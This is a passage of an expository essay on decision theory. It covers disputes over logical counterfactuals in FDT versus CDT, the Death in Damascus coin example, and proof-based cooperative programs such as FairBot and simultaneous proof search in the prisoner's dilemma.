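In both graphs, once one knows the output, the forecast gives no more information about the act. But changing the output changes the forecast only in the first graph, so the agent should take one box there and both boxes in the second. Adding more facts to the graph might settle the direction of the arrow, but part of the construction still relies on intuition. This approach, like EDT, also counts some gains twice if the agent divides its belief as a thirder would.

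In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues that there are no computational logical counterfactuals. In her terms, such a counterfactual would suppose something false about a program's behaviour, for instance that it returns one result when it really returns another. Her argument concerns mathematical theories strong enough to prove what a program returns whenever it returns something. Since FDT depends on these counterfactuals, she concludes that nobody can properly formalise it. She also defends a weaker conclusion, that the problem of defining them is difficult, impossible or badly posed, and she thinks the problem is philosophical as well as technical. She criticises the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published, not every related theory.

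A theory of this strength can prove that the ten-line program returns "both boxes" with a seed of 4, so adding "it returns 'one box'" produces a contradiction. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up part of the theory, and the supposition doesn't determine which part. In a simple case, replacing both calls to `agent()` still gives a definite answer. Someone who only wants good advice may not care whether this is a counterfactual or merely a calculation about a different program. The distinction matters for FDT as a general theory, because somebody has to specify which calls to replace.

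### Whether CDT has the same problem

Defenders of FDT reply that CDT needs strange suppositions too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that follows CDT, takes both boxes in front of a perfect Predictor, and is then asked what it would have got by taking one. It answers that it would have got nothing, which supposes that a Predictor it knows to be perfect would have made a mistake. They argue that CDT requires the agent to imagine something logically impossible, that it acts differently while its decision function returns the same output.

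Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists suppose this. When they consider what would happen if someone took one box, they consider a situation in which her decision function returns "one box". None of the detailed versions of CDT, such as those of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms, needs an impossible proposition to evaluate an ordinary option.

This answer is right about most agents, who could have had different decision functions. For an agent that is certain of its code, a causal decision theorist can suppose that a fault in the original's computer changed the last step. The computer would then have run the program incorrectly, so nothing mathematically false would have to be true. The supposition may still require a small miracle, with the consequences for bets on the laws of nature that Ahmed pointed out.

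Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT's suppositions give bad advice. In their version of a well-known problem, Death is coming for a man tomorrow and will be in whichever city Death has predicted he will choose. He can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and values his life at $1,000,000. Death predicts him perfectly, so he should stay and save the $1,000. But under CDT, the more he expects to stay, the better fleeing looks. The two options are equally good when he thinks he will stay with a probability of 0.5005:

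stay: 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

flee: 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,500.

Now someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so if he lets it decide, he has an even chance of surviving. Under CDT, letting the coin decide is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, the same as either option without the coin. He therefore refuses to pay the dollar, even though he knows he is certain to die without the coin.

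Schwarz says most causal decision theorists wouldn't agree that CDT gives the wrong answer in cases like this. Refusing the coin is still hard to defend, since the man himself believes it is his only chance. CDT's counterfactuals are better defined than FDT's, but the advice they support can be worse.

### Searching for both proofs at once

Some designers avoid counterpossibles by building agents that act on proofs about each other. In open-source game theory, programs read each other's source code before they play. *Math for AI safety* describes CliqueBot, the simplest cooperative program in a prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so it defects against a copy with one extra space.

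*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses Löb's theorem to get a better outcome. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, a proof that they cooperate would lead both programs to find it and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so they cooperate. The same theorem costs the other agent $5, but it helps here because the statement that makes itself true is that both programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves the same result for a program whose proof search is limited, provided the limit is large enough.

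*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares this game with Newcomb's problem, since each player's choice depends on what the other can work out about it. But FairBot doesn't compare the payoffs of its two options, and it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would get more by defecting. The same paper's PrudentBot defects against such a program.

FairBot defects only when its search fails, so a real version has to give up at some point. In two posts from late 2026, an author who finds this unsatisfactory tries a different design:

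```
def bot(opponent):
    for proof in all_proofs():
        if proof establishes "I should cooperate":
            return "cooperate"
        if proof establishes "I should defect":
            return "defect"
```

The program acts on whichever proof it finds first. The designer has to replace "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" with exact statements about the two programs.

The first attempt is by transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*. The program cooperates if it proves that there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it first proves that it will cooperate. The second condition resembles the chicken rule, but the program could meet it only if arithmetic were inconsistent, so it never defects. It cooperates with a copy of itself, and runs forever against an opponent that always defects. The author calls this a dead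 end.

*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) presents a version from 3 December that keeps the condition for cooperating and changes the one for defecting. The program defects if it proves that a proof of its opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own. It cooperates with its copy and defects against an opponent that always defects, without giving up on a search. Like FairBot, it fails to exploit an opponent that always cooperates. The author found the two conditions by having a computer try many possibilities, and has no rationale for them. The computer ran out of time on the game between two copies, and the AI model Claude found the missing step in the proof.

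So far these programs only play the prisoner's dilemma, and their conditions depend on what the opponent does, not on each act's payoff. To use the design in Newcomb's problem, "I should take one box" would have to be replaced with a statement that compares the payoffs of both choices. The new design would also have to prevent the agent from proving that the choice it rejects pays nothing just because the agent never makes that choice.
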